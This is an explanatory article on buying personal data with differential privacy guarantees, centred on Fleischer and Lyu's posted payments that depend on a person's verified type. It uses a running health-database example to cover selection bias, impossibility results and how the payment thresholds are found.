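# Buying data with posted payments that depend on a person's verified type

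## The problem of buying data from people who can refuse

Paying people for the use of their personal data is a problem in mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested people to serve a stated goal. Suppose a medical researcher wants to know how many people in a population have a certain illness. The records exist, but each person must consent before the researcher may use hers, and she may want money for it. How much she wants often depends on the fact the researcher hopes to learn, such as whether she has the illness. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) began the formal study of such purchases with auctions. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (Fleischer and Lyu, 2012) proposed instead that the buyer publish a payment for each type of person, which people can accept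 or refuse but not negotiate.

### Types and costs

Fleischer and Lyu imagine a database of n people. Each person has a type, a fact about her from a finite list, and the buyer wants to know how many people are of type 1. Nobody can lie about her type, because the buyer can verify it once she consents. Ghosh and Roth suggest that the buyer could do this using a record a hospital already holds, or by taking a blood or saliva sample. But a person can hide or misstate her privacy cost, the smallest payment for which she would let the buyer use her data.

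Costs differ from person to person, and can differ systematically between types. Fleischer and Lyu give the example of a public database of cars that have been in accidents. The owner of a damaged car can no longer sell it at the price of an undamaged one, so he has more to lose from disclosure than someone whose car has a clean record. Ligett and Roth (2018), in *Take it or Leave it*, similarly note that people with an embarrassing medical condition may want extra pay to reveal it.

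Fleischer and Lyu capture this dependence by giving each type its own probability distribution of costs. A person's cost is a random draw from the distribution for her type. Everyone, including the buyer, knows the distributions, but only the person herself knows her type and her cost. Assuming that the distributions are known is demanding, and Ligett and Roth single out this assumption as the main difference from their own approach.

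As a running example, suppose a health database covers 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 have a certain condition (type 1) and 8,000 do not (type 2). The buyer wants to learn how many people have the condition.

### Differential privacy

Before anyone can put a price on privacy there has to be a unit in which to measure its loss. The usual choice is differential privacy, a limit on how far one person's data can change the odds of any output. Call two databases adjacent if they differ in a single person's record. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent databases D and D′ and every set I of possible outputs,

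Pr[A(D) ∈ I] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ I].

The number ε is the privacy level, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 0.1, as in the running example, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. An event with a 4% chance without her record has at most a 4.42% chance with it. There is no agreed value for ε. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, found experiments that used values from 0.01 to 7, often without a reason.

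The standard way to meet the definition is to add noise. Changing one record moves a count of people by at most 1. Before publishing the count, the buyer adds a random number from the Laplace distribution with mean zero and scale b, whose density at x is

(1/2b) · exp(−|x|/b),

a sharp peak at zero with tails that fall away exponentially on both sides. Suppose the true count is 2,000 in one database and 2,001 in an adjacent one. Any published figure lies at nearly the same distance from both, the two distances differing by at most 1, so its density under one count is at most e^(1/b) times its density under the other. Setting b = 1/ε turns that factor into e^ε, which is what the definition asks for. With ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, and the noise exceeds 30 people in either direction about one time in twenty. On a count of 2,000 that hardly matters.

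The guarantee is appealing partly because it needs no assumption about what an attacker already knows. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the technology relatively mature and notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau use it. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote the agency's advice on judging claims about it, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. Economic models also continue to rely on it. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (2026) studies people who pool their data but care about privacy to different degrees, and uses differential privacy to measure what each of them loses.

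### From privacy loss to money

Differential privacy suits pricing because limiting how much a person's record can change the probability of any outcome also limits her expected loss. Pai and Roth (2018), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, define it in terms of expected utility. Whatever non-negative utility a person assigns to the possible outcomes, changing her record changes her expected utility by a factor of at most e^ε. The same limit applies to later consequences of the published figure, such as an insurer's decision.

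Ghosh and Roth turn this into a cost in two steps. Let v be the expected value, to one person, of the future events she cares about if the buyer does not use her data. If the buyer does use it, that expectation can change by at most (e^ε − 1)v. For small ε, e^ε − 1 is close to ε, so the most she stands to lose is roughly

privacy cost = ε · v.

This is the linear cost model, where v is the person's private cost per unit of privacy loss. The approximation is good at ε = 0.1, where the exact bound for v = $100 is $10.52 and the linear bound is $10.

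Hsu and colleagues give an example of what might determine v. Smokers fear that their health insurer will find out that they smoke and raise their premiums, by an average of $1,274. Suppose a smoker thinks there is a 20% chance that the insurer will conclude she smokes even if she stays out of a study, perhaps because somebody sees her smoking in the street. Her expected loss without taking part is then $254.80. Taking part at ε = 0.1 adds at most $26.80, so she should ask for that much in compensation. The linear formula gives $25.48.

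This reading has two limits. First, the bound covers only harm that reaches her through the study's output, so it excludes harm from a neighbour who sees her posting a blood sample. Second, it counts only the difference her participation makes. If the study finds that smoking is more dangerous than anyone thought, all smokers may pay higher premiums, including those who refused, and no payment for taking part compensates for that. The linear form also has critics, but it makes costs easy to compare across people and privacy levels.

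In the running example, v is uniform between $0 and $200 for people with the condition (type 1) and between $0 and $100 for people without it (type 2). At ε = 0.1, privacy costs are therefore uniform between $0 and $20 for type 1 and between $0 and $10 for type 2.

### One price for everyone

Suppose the buyer makes the obvious offer, a single price of $5 to anyone who consents. A quarter of the people with the condition have costs of $5 or less, so 500 of the 2,000 accept. Half of the people without it have costs that low, so 4,000 of the 8,000 accept. The buyer spends $22,500 on 4,500 records and finds the condition in 11.1% of them, while the true rate is 20%. Scaling up to the whole database gives an estimate of about 1,111 cases, which is 889 too few. This error is much larger than the privacy noise.

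This is selection bias: the people who accept differ from the people who refuse in the very respect that the buyer is measuring. Ghosh and Roth point out that earlier work on differential privacy had hidden the problem by supposing that some small reward would bring people in, without asking which people. Nor does a bigger sample help by itself, as higher flat prices show (the numbers are expected values):

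| Flat price | Type 1 accepting | Type 2 accepting | Share with the condition | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 500 | 4,000 | 11.1% | $22,500 |
| $10 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 11.1% | $90,000 |
| $15 | 1,500 | 8,000 | 15.8% | $142,500 |
| $20 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20.0% | $200,000 |

Raising the price from $5 to $10 doubles the sample and quadruples the bill but leaves the bias unchanged. The bias disappears only at $20, which covers the highest privacy cost in the population. Hsu and colleagues use this approach in their own model, paying everyone the same amount based on a maximum cost. But the privacy costs of all 10,000 people total about $60,000, so about $140,000 of the $200,000 paid is more than was needed to cover those costs. If costs have no upper limit, which Fleischer and Lyu allow, no price is high enough to cover everyone's.

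Field evidence supports this concern. In the winter of 2020–21, researchers sent blood-sample kits for COVID-19 antibody testing to 882 randomly selected Chicago households and randomly offered each $0, $100 or $500 to return a sample. *Nonrepresentativeness in Population Health Research* (Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) compares participation by neighbourhood. Without payment, 8.9% of households in mostly White neighbourhoods took part, against 4.4% in mostly non-White ones. The gap widened at $100, to 25.9% against 11.3%, and nearly closed only at $500, with 30.0% against 28.7%. *Selection bias in voluntary random testing*, also by Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a skew in health risk too. Households that took part for $0 or $100 averaged 3.9 on a ten-point index of local COVID-19 risk, against 5.3 for everyone invited. Only 134 households received the $500 offer, and people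 may have declined out of distrust or inconvenience as much as concern for privacy. Still, the pattern is close to the one in the table, where a flat price has to be very high before the sample is representative.

Raising the price can even make the sample more biased. Statistics Norway ran a survey on work during the 2020 lockdown in which some people, chosen at random, had a chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) measured the bias directly, using the agency's official records on the whole population. The best odds of winning raised participation from 45.7% to 51.6%. But participants who had no chance of a card had earned 18% more than the population average before the lockdown, and those with the best odds had earned 30% more. Reweighting the answers by age, gender, schooling and immigration status left substantial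 bias. In the running example, a higher price never makes the sample worse because of the uniform costs, but a real buyer cannot count on this.

### Honest answers and willing participants

Any better scheme must account for people acting in their own interest. Economists have standard conditions for this, which come in stronger and weaker versions.

In a direct mechanism, the buyer asks people to report their costs, then uses the reports to decide whose data to buy and what to pay. A person answers truthfully if she reports her real cost. When the buyer instead makes an offer that people can only accept or refuse, Fleischer and Lyu say that a person decides truthfully if she accepts when the payment covers her cost and refuses when it does not.

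A scheme is dominant-strategy truthful if answering truthfully is best for each person whatever the others do. The flat $5 offer meets this definition because someone with a cost of $4 gains $1 by accepting, no matter how many of her neighbours accept.

Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement, under which answering truthfully need only be best on average, given that the others do so and that everyone's beliefs about costs are right. Suppose the buyer divides $22,500 equally among all who accept. If people accept whenever their cost is below $5, about 4,500 will accept and each will get about $5, so the rule is sensible to follow as long as the others follow it. But if 9,000 people accept, each gets only $2.50, and a person with a cost of $4 would have done better to refuse.

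The participation conditions concern whether a truthful person can lose by joining. A scheme is ex post individually rational if she does not lose in any outcome, as when a person whose cost is $4 is guaranteed $5. It is interim individually rational if she does not lose on average. For example, a coin toss could pay $12 on heads and nothing on tails to a person whose cost is $5. This meets the interim condition because she gains $1 on average, but fails the ex post condition because she loses $5 on tails.

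Ghosh and Roth require their auctions to meet the stronger version of both conditions. Fleischer and Lyu require only the weaker versions, so their results depend on the cost distributions being correct. They acknowledge this, and add that most Bayesian schemes like theirs become meaningless when the shared beliefs are false.

### What the buyer has to balance

The buyer wants a small error, a low price, truthful answers from people who are free to refuse, and protection for those people's privacy. Both papers call an estimate k-accurate if the chance of missing the true count by k or more is at most one third. The exact count with Laplace noise of scale 10 is 11-accurate, and the estimate from the $5 sample is far less accurate.

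These aims conflict. If the buyer halves ε to 0.05, every privacy cost halves, and a flat price of $2.50 brings in the same 4,500 people for $11,250. But the scale of the noise on a count doubles, from 10 to 20. *Privacy Data Pricing* (2025) describes the same tradeoff in data markets generally, where the noise that protects people makes the data worth less to buyers. The selection bias doesn't change, because changing ε scales everyone's cost by the same factor.

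A person's payment and her decision whether to sell can also reveal information about her type. Fleischer and Lyu require both the payments and the estimate to satisfy differential privacy, since an outsider who sees what a person received might work out her type. At a flat payment of $5, 5,500 people refuse, of whom 1,500 (27.3%) have the condition. A buyer who knows how costs differ by type and initially put the chance that a person is ill at 20% can therefore raise it if she refuses, so she loses some privacy without being paid.

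## Why asking people for their price fails when the price reveals the data

A buyer can publish payments and let people accept or refuse, or can ask everyone to name their privacy cost and then decide whose data to buy. Paying everyone a flat price that they all accept costs far more than the sum of their privacy costs, and a buyer who knew each person's cost could avoid much of the difference. But people with the condition tend to have higher costs, so anyone who states her cost honestly also tells the buyer something about her health.

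### What a buyer can learn from a price

Suppose all 10,000 people honestly report v, their cost per unit of privacy loss. Nobody without the condition has a v above $100, so a report of $150 proves that a person has it. All 8,000 people without the condition and about 1,000 people with it report less than $100, so a report in that range lowers the probability that a person has the condition from 20% to 11.1%. Every report therefore changes that probability.

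The buyer might not need to open a record or pay anyone. Half of the people with the condition report a price above $100, so the buyer can count those reports and double the number to estimate about 2,000 cases, with a standard error of about 45. Pai and Roth describe the same danger in a survey of AIDS. If the reported values form a high cluster and a low one, the surveyor may learn the statistic from the clusters alone. People who foresee this have a reason to misreport their values.

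A refusal can also reveal information. At a flat $5, it raises the probability that a person has the condition from 20% to about 27%, and at a flat $10 it proves that she has it, since everyone without the condition accepts. Pai and Roth point out that a person may accept less than her data is worth to her because she would also lose some privacy by refusing such an offer.

With posted payments, the buyer can keep a refusal from revealing a person's type. *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (2023) summarises the method, which is to make the probability of accepting the same for everyone, whatever their data. The buyer has no similar way to remove information about type from an honestly reported cost.

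### Sensitive and insensitive values

Whether this leak matters depends on what people count as a loss of privacy. Ghosh and Roth distinguish two models. In the insensitive value model, which they use for their auctions, a person loses privacy only when the buyer uses her record, and the buyer may use her reported v in any way. In the sensitive value model, her private data consists of her type and her v, so she also loses privacy if her report affects what others see.

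If a person reports a v of $150 and the buyer never opens her record, she has lost nothing in the insensitive model, but in the sensitive model she has lost something if a different report from her would have changed the odds of any estimate or total bill. In Ghosh and Roth's example of why she might care, Alice visits an oncologist and then asks much more for her privacy, so anyone who notices the increase can guess the reason.

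### The impossibility theorem of Ghosh and Roth

In the sensitive value model, Ghosh and Roth prove that if costs can be arbitrarily large and can have any relation to people's types, no individually rational direct mechanism can protect the reported costs and also be k-accurate for any k below n/2. A buyer can guarantee an error of at most n/2 with no data. In the running example, a buyer who always announces 5,000 is never wrong by more than 5,000.

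The proof starts by showing that an accurate estimate uses up a minimum amount of privacy. Suppose that with the actual records the estimate exceeds 5,000 at most half the time. (If it more often exceeds 5,000, the same argument works in the other direction.) Now give everyone the condition. An accurate estimate must then exceed 5,000 at least two thirds of the time. If person i's privacy loss is εᵢ, changing her record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^εᵢ. Changing all the records therefore gives

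2/3 ≤ ½ · e^(ε₁ + … + εₙ), so ε₁ + … + εₙ ≥ ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288.

Since the buyer must cover everyone's cost, the total payment is at least 0.288 times the smallest v in the population. If everyone's v is at least $1 million, the buyer pays at least about $288,000.

But the buyer also sees the total payment, so differential privacy applies to it. If a bill has zero probability under one set of reports, it must have zero probability under every other set, because e^ε times zero is zero. A bill below $288,000 is therefore impossible even when people hardly care about privacy. Repeating the argument with a v of $1 billion rules out every bill below $288 million, and ever larger values of v rule out every finite bill.

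Ghosh and Roth call capping the costs that people may report an unsatisfying solution, because people with costs above the cap will stay away and the selection bias will return.

### Lemma 2.1: knowing the cost distributions is not enough

In that theorem the buyer knows nothing about how costs relate to types. Fleischer and Lyu let the buyer know each type's cost distribution, but their Lemma 2.1 still shows that if costs have no upper limit, no direct mechanism can be Bayesian incentive compatible, interim individually rational, perfectly data private and k-accurate for any k below n/2.

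Perfect data privacy requires the buyer to pay a person at least her privacy cost εv in expectation if the buyer's belief about her type changes for any reason. This applies even if the buyer never opens her record but her reported cost suggests what is in it.

The proof has three steps.

1. **The buyer has to read something.** Otherwise the estimate has the same distribution whatever the data. To be accurate, it would have to fall within k of zero at least two thirds of the time, in case nobody has the condition, and within k of n at least two thirds of the time, in case everybody has it. These ranges do not overlap when k is below n/2, and the two probabilities add up to more than one. Opening records without reading costs would not help, because a payment set without knowing a person's cost would be too low for some people.

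2. **The buyer has to pay for reading a report.** The lemma considers distributions under which every possible cost is more likely for one type than for the other. Any honest report then changes the buyer's belief, so perfect data privacy requires a payment.

3. **A person can gain by exaggerating.** Let π be the probability that the buyer reads her report. It cannot depend on what she writes, since the buyer decides whether to read the report before knowing its contents. If her expected payment for an honest report is P, her expected gain is P − πεv. If she claims a higher cost v′, the buyer must pay her at least πεv′ on average, because a person whose cost really was v′ would otherwise lose by taking part. Exaggerating therefore pays whenever v′ is greater than P/(πε).

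For example, suppose v is $50, ε is 0.1, the buyer reads her report with probability one half, and an honest report earns her $6 on average. Her expected privacy cost is $2.50, so she gains $3.50. If she claims a v of $1,000, the buyer must pay her at least $50 on average, and she gains at least $47.50. Any claim above $120 would pay her more than an honest report. The buyer could raise the payment for honest reports, but with no upper limit on costs, she can always make a higher claim that pays more.

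The known distributions do not help with any of these steps. They are part of the problem in the second step, because they let the buyer turn a reported cost into a probability that the person has the condition.

The lemma holds only if v has no upper limit, so it does not apply to the running example, where v never exceeds $200. There, the third step implies that the buyer must pay an average of $20 for each report, whatever it contains, or people will claim to have the highest cost. Reading all 10,000 reports therefore costs $200,000, the same as paying everyone the flat price that they all accept, so the buyer can ask people for their costs but saves no money by doing so.

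Honest reporting is essential too. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) describes a scheme that pays each person ε times the v she reports and publishes a noisy count. If outsiders cannot see her payment, the count is accurate and honest people do not lose, but everyone can earn more by reporting a higher v.

### Why the revelation principle does not help

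Economists usually have good reason to consider only direct mechanisms, which ask people to report their private information. According to the revelation principle, any outcome that people reach in equilibrium under some set of rules can also be reached by a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is best. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives a short proof. Suppose that under the original rules a person with private information t does best to send the message m(t). Now add a clerk who asks people for their private information and sends the matching message for them. If the person lies, the clerk sends a message that she could have sent under the original rules but chose not to. She therefore does best to tell the truth, and the outcome is unchanged.

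This seems to contradict the lemma. If a posted menu works, the buyer should be able to turn it into a direct mechanism that works. Suppose a menu pays $10 to people with the condition and $5 to people without it. Half of each group accepts, so 20% of those who refuse have the condition, the same share as in the whole population. In the direct version, the buyer asks all 10,000 people for their costs and accepts on behalf of everyone whose payment would cover her cost. The same 5,000 people sell their data for the same payments.

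But the buyer now learns that a person who reports a v of $150 has the condition, even though she receives nothing. If a person reports $70, the buyer also has to open her record, because her privacy cost is $7 and she would accept $10 but not $5. Fleischer and Lyu conclude that the direct version isn't perfectly data private, because the buyer reads everyone's data and compensates only some of them. Paying the other 5,000 people for their reports would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

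The revelation principle is sound, but its proof assumes that people care only about the outcome, meaning who sells and for how much. Here they also care about what the buyer learns during the process. Pai and Roth leave open whether the principle holds when people have preferences about the mechanism as well as its outcome. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021) notes that it can also fail when the information a designer may collect is limited.

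### What a trusted intermediary changes

If the trouble is what the buyer finds out, someone else could read the reports. Suppose the hospital that holds the records asks people for their costs, works out who would accept the menu, and tells the buyer only what the buyer would have learned if people had responded to the menu themselves. The hospital learns their costs, but it already knew their types, and the direct mechanism works as the revelation principle predicts. *Private From Whom?* (2025) mentions similar earlier work, in which a trusted randomising device can carry out any choice rule with full privacy. Lemma 2.1 therefore depends on people wanting to hide their type from whoever reads the reports. Fleischer and Lyu say they have in mind a mechanism that is separate from the database and that people may not trust.

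A trusted intermediary is not enough for a buyer who doesn't know the cost distributions. Ghosh and Roth's theorem holds even with one, because it covers only what outsiders could infer from the estimate and the total payment. Nissim and colleagues prove a similar result for outsiders who see the estimate but no payments.

Their proof begins with 10,000 people who do not have the condition and do not care about privacy. It gives the first person the condition and an enormous v, then reduces her v to zero, and repeats this for each person in turn. The mechanism cannot pay her more when her v is enormous than when it is zero, because people who do not care about privacy would then pretend to care. Since her payment is limited but her possible loss is not, she avoids a loss only if her data hardly affects the estimate. Nissim and colleagues take this to mean that changing her data shifts the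 probability of any set of estimates by less than 1/(6n), or one in 60,000. All 20,000 changes together then shift it by less than a third. An accurate estimate needs a shift of at least a third, because it must exceed 5,000 at most a third of the time at the start, when nobody has the condition, and at least two thirds of the time at the end, when everyone does.

This argument assumes that a tiny shift in probability could cause a person any amount of harm. Nissim and colleagues show that random sampling is enough if people are willing to ignore small risks. For instance, a buyer could pay everyone a fixed amount and use only 100 records chosen at random, giving each person a 1% chance of selection. In the running example, the standard error would be 400 cases.

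They also design a direct mechanism for people who mind revealing their costs only because a high cost suggests the sensitive type. It divides a budget B into equal shares of B/n, pays one share to each person whose v is at most B/(2εn), and counts everyone else as not having the condition. A person with the condition and a very high cost is not paid, but she loses no privacy because the published count is the same as if she were healthy. The mechanism is accurate only if there are few such people. In the running example, a budget of $200,000 would miss about 1,000 of the 2,000 cases, and including everyone would take $400,000. Ligett and Roth instead avoid the original theorem by changing both the mechanism and the way people experience privacy costs.

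Fleischer and Lyu can avoid the impossibility result because knowing the distributions lets them define a loss more narrowly. In the impossibility proofs, a person suffers a loss if the estimate depends on her cost at all. When the hospital runs the $10 and $5 menu, the estimate depends on whether her cost is low enough to accept. But both types accept equally often, so the buyer learns nothing about her type from whether she accepts. The posted menu achieves the same thing without the hospital's help, and people who refuse it never have to tell anyone their costs.

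## Writing a menu with one payment for each type

Fleischer and Lyu avoid the selection bias of a flat price by choosing the acceptance rate first and the payments second. The buyer picks a rate, such as one half, and then works out, for each type, the payment that half its people would accept. The buyer has to know how costs vary within each type, but not any one person's cost or how many people belong to each type.

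### The procedure

Let F_j(x) be the probability that a person of type j has a v, or cost per unit of privacy loss, of at most x. With n people in the database and a privacy level of ε, the buyer takes these steps:

1. Choose an acceptance rate c between 0 and 1.
2. For each type j, find the cost threshold α_j at which F_j(α_j) = c.
3. Offer everyone the same contract, which promises a person of type j an expected payment of ε · α_j.
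4. Record who accepts, and verify the types of those people only.
5. Count the people of type 1 among them, add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to this count, and divide the sum by c.
6. Publish the result, or 0 if it is negative, or n if it is larger than n.

The contract promises an expected payment because the buyer adds noise to each payment to protect privacy.

Suppose the buyer in the running example chooses c = 0.5. Half of the people with the condition have a v of $100 or less, and half of the people without it have a v of $50 or less. At ε = 0.1, the menu therefore pays $10 to people with the condition and $5 to people without it.

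| | With the condition (type 1) | Without it (type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost threshold α | $100 | $50 |
| Expected payment, ε · α | $10 | $5 |
| Expected number accepting | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Expected total payment | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The buyer can expect to get 5,000 records for $30,000, with 20% of them from people with the condition, the same share as in the whole database. A flat price of about $5.56 would also buy 5,000 records, for about $27,800, but only 11.1% of them would come from people with the condition.

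To respond, a person only needs to know whether her cost is above or below the payment for her type, not exactly what it is. Fleischer and Lyu consider this an advantage of posted prices.

The buyer cannot know the bill in advance because it depends on how many people have the condition, which is what the buyer is trying to learn. If n₁ people have the condition, the expected bill is $25,000 plus $2.50 for each of them. It ranges from $25,000 if nobody has the condition to $50,000 if everybody does.

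Auction theorists also sometimes fix the probability of a trade before the price. In *The Simple Economics of Approximately Optimal Auctions*, Alaei, Fu and colleagues (2012) build auctions from the best way to sell to a single customer with a given probability. If the customer's valuation is uniform between 0 and 1, a price of 1 − q makes a sale with probability q. Similarly, if a data buyer faces costs uniform between 0 and H, a threshold of c · H makes a purchase with probability c.

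But a seller can choose a different probability for each group of customers. Alaei and colleagues recall the standard rule that a monopolist should divide supply between two markets so that the last unit sold in each adds the same revenue. A data buyer who cared only about the number of records would likewise equalise the cost of the last record across types. In the running example this leads to the flat price, because with these uniform costs one more record from any type adds twice that type's current payment to the bill. The menu costs about $2,200 more for the same number of records because it keeps acceptance rates equal across types.

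### Why equal acceptance rates give the right answer

Each of the n₁ people with the condition accepts with probability c, so on average c · n₁ of them accept. The estimate adds Laplace noise to the number who accept and divides the result by c. The noise averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average n₁ over many repetitions. For example, if c is 0.5, 1,012 people with the condition accept and the noise is −7, the estimate is (1,012 − 7)/0.5 = 2,010. Dividing by c magnifies the noise and the chance variation in who accepts, so a lower acceptance rate makes the estimate less accurate.

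The last step, which replaces impossible values with 0 or n, can introduce a small bias. If nobody has the condition, the estimate before this step is pure noise with a scale of 20, and it is negative half the time. Replacing the negative values with zero raises the average from 0 to 10 cases. But the step never makes an individual estimate worse, because the true count lies between 0 and n, so any change moves the estimate towards it. With a true count near 2,000, the step almost never changes the estimate.

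Survey statisticians have a definition that fits the menu well. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, call a set of respondents representative of a variable if the average probability of responding is the same in every category of that variable. They also give a formula for the bias that arises when it is not. If y is the quantity of interest and ρ is a person's probability of responding, the average of y among respondents is off by approximately

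covariance of y and ρ ÷ average of ρ.

To apply this to the flat $5 price, let y be 1 for people with the condition and 0 for everyone else. The acceptance rates are 25% and 50%, the average rate is 45%, and the covariance is −0.04. The bias is −0.04/0.45, or about −8.9 percentage points, which is the gap between 20% and 11.1%. A flat $10 is just as biased because it doubles both acceptance rates, which doubles the covariance and the average. Under the menu, ρ is 0.5 for both types, so the covariance and the bias are zero.

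A buyer who knows the cost distributions could also correct the flat-price sample by dividing the count for each type by that type's acceptance rate. At $5, about 500 people with the condition accept, so the buyer estimates that 500/0.25 = 2,000 people have it. This costs $22,500, less than the menu, but the estimate varies more because it relies on fewer people with the condition. The larger drawback is that refusing a flat price still reveals something about a person's type.

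Both methods fail if the buyer has the distributions wrong. Nissim and colleagues point out this weakness in Fleischer and Lyu's mechanism. If v actually goes up to $250 for people with the condition, only 40% of them (about 800) accept $10, and the buyer estimates 1,600 cases instead of 2,000.

### Records with several attributes

Schouten and colleagues also define a stronger form of representativeness, in which every individual is equally likely to respond. The menu does not meet this definition, because a person's type and cost fully determine whether they accept. The sample therefore has the right share of each type but may be unrepresentative in other ways.

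For instance, suppose half of the 2,000 people with the condition smoke, and smokers care more about privacy. At $10, 40% of the smokers and 60% of the non-smokers accept. The overall rate is still 50%, so the estimate of 2,000 cases is right. But only 400 smokers with the condition accept, so a buyer who estimated their number by dividing by 50% would get 800 instead of 1,000.

Fleischer and Lyu's solution is to treat each combination of attributes as a type. With two yes-or-no attributes, such as the condition and smoking, there are four types and the menu has four payments. In general, d attributes with h possible values each give h^d types. If D₁ to D_d are a person's attributes, each written as a number from 1 to h, the buyer can number the types by

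1 + (D₁ − 1) + (D₂ − 1) · h + … + (D_d − 1) · h^(d−1),

which treats the attributes as the digits of a number in base h. The formula that Fleischer and Lyu print uses powers of d instead, and can give different records the same number. With two attributes of three values each, it makes both (3, 1) and (1, 2) type 6.

The number of types grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 types, which is fewer than ten people per type on average in a database of 10,000, and the buyer needs a cost distribution for each type. But types with the same distribution can share a payment. If smoking makes no difference to the distribution of costs either among people with the condition or among people without it, two payments are still enough.

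### When no payment gives the right acceptance rate

Until now, each F_j has been continuous, so some threshold gives exactly the acceptance rate the buyer wants. If costs take only a few values, such as round numbers, F_j rises in steps and may skip that rate. Suppose that among people with the condition, 40% have a v of $60, 40% have a v of $140, and 20% have a v of $180. At ε = 0.1, a payment of $6 attracts 40% of them and a payment of $14 attracts 80%, but no payment attracts exactly half.

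In auction design, a nearby value can be enough. In *Bayesian Auctions with Efficient Queries* (2018), a seller can ask for the value that a customer's valuation reaches with a given probability, and gets a neighbouring value if there is no exact match. But for a data buyer, rounding a payment brings back the selection bias. If the payment for people without the condition stays at $5, rounding the payment for people with it up to $14 gives a sample in which 28.6% have the condition, and rounding it down to $6 gives one in which 16.7% do.

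Fleischer and Lyu instead choose at random between the two neighbouring payments. Let α⁻ and α⁺ be the thresholds just below and just above the target, with acceptance rates c⁻ and c⁺. If the buyer uses α⁺ with probability β and α⁻ otherwise, the overall acceptance rate is

(1 − β) · c⁻ + β · c⁺.

Setting this equal to c and solving for β gives

β = (c − c⁻) / (c⁺ − c⁻).

In the example, β is (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4), or 0.25. The payment for people with the condition is therefore $14 with probability 0.25 and $6 with probability 0.75. On average, half of them accept.

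The buyer should make a separate draw for each person, which is possible because different people can receive different contracts. If a single draw set the payment for everyone, either 800 or 1,600 people with the condition would accept. The estimate would then be about 1,600 or about 3,200, which is correct on average but never close to the true value of 2,000.

Mixing payments also saves money. The 800 people with the lowest cost accept either payment and receive $8 on average, or $6,400 in total. Of the 800 people with a v of $140, about 200 get the $14 offer and accept it, which adds $2,800. The buyer therefore pays $9,200 for 1,000 records. Offering $14 to a random 62.5% of people with the condition would yield the same number of records but cost $14,000.

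The acceptance rates are equal only on average over the random draws, however, so a buyer who remembers which menu a person refused learns something about whether she has the condition. If she refused a menu of $6 and $5, the buyer's estimate of the probability that she has it rises from 20% to 23.1%, and if she refused $14 and $5, it falls to 9.1%. Fleischer and Lyu's claim that the mechanism remains perfectly data private holds only if the buyer doesn't know which menu each person refused. The buyer can ensure this by handing out the menus in identical sealed envelopes and letting people who refuse destroy theirs. Choosing a rate that needs no randomising also avoids the problem. In this example, payments of exactly $6 and $4 work at c = 0.4.

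### Finding the thresholds by search

If the buyer has no formula for F_j but can look up its value at any given cost, binary search finds the threshold. Suppose the buyer wants c = 0.3 for people with the condition in the running example, whose v lies between $0 and $200. The midpoint, $100, gives an acceptance rate of 50%, which is too high, so the threshold is below $100. The next midpoint, $50, gives 25%, which is too low, and $75 gives 37.5%, which is too high. Each lookup halves the remaining range, so the search converges on the threshold of $60. If costs have no upper limit, the buyer can first keep doubling a trial value until the acceptance rate is above c.

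Fleischer and Lyu stop the search when the range is narrower than 1/n, which is $0.0001 for 10,000 people. With a starting range of $200, this takes 21 lookups. The buyer then randomises between the two ends of the range, as with costs that come in steps, so the acceptance rate is exactly c. Each threshold used is less than 1/n above the exact one, so Fleischer and Lyu conclude that the search adds at most 1 to the expected total payment. Because each payment is ε times a threshold, this limit can be tightened to ε, which is 10 cents for the whole purchase at ε = 0.1.

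A search takes far more work if the buyer can only offer payments to people of a known type and see who accepts. *Pricing Query Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2021) describes such a search for a median. The searcher offers the midpoint price repeatedly until the acceptance rate is clearly above or below 50%, then moves to the half of the range that contains the median. The search ends once a price's acceptance rate is close enough to 50%. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of offers grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Even at a single price, measuring an acceptance rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 answers. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 9,600, almost as many as there are people in the database.

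Payments with acceptance rates close to the target are the hardest to identify as too high or too low, but mistakes about them also do the least harm. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) analyses searches that allow a margin of error around the target rate, c. The simplest method repeats each question many times, and the number of answers it needs is proportional to c(1 − c) divided by the square of the margin. A target of 90% therefore takes about a third as many answers as a target of 50% with the same margin. The margin a buyer can allow depends on the accuracy they want. At c = 0.5, if the true acceptance rate among people with the condition is one percentage point too low, the estimate falls short by 40 cases.

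## Checking truthfulness, participation and privacy

The menu gives the right answer only if people truthfully accept exactly when the payment covers their privacy cost. Fleischer and Lyu prove that doing so is in each person's interest and that the buyer learns nothing about the type of anyone who refuses. Their proofs assume that a person who sells her data loses exactly ε · v. The running example below uses c = 0.5, so the menu pays an average of $10 to people with the condition and $5 to people without it.

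### Deciding whether to accept

A person of type j who accepts expects a payment of ε · α_j and bears a cost of ε · v, so her expected gain is

ε · (α_j − v).

She neither gains nor loses by refusing, so she does best to accept when v is at most α_j and to refuse otherwise. For example, a woman with the condition who accepts gains $2 on average if her v is $80 and loses $3 on average if it is $130.

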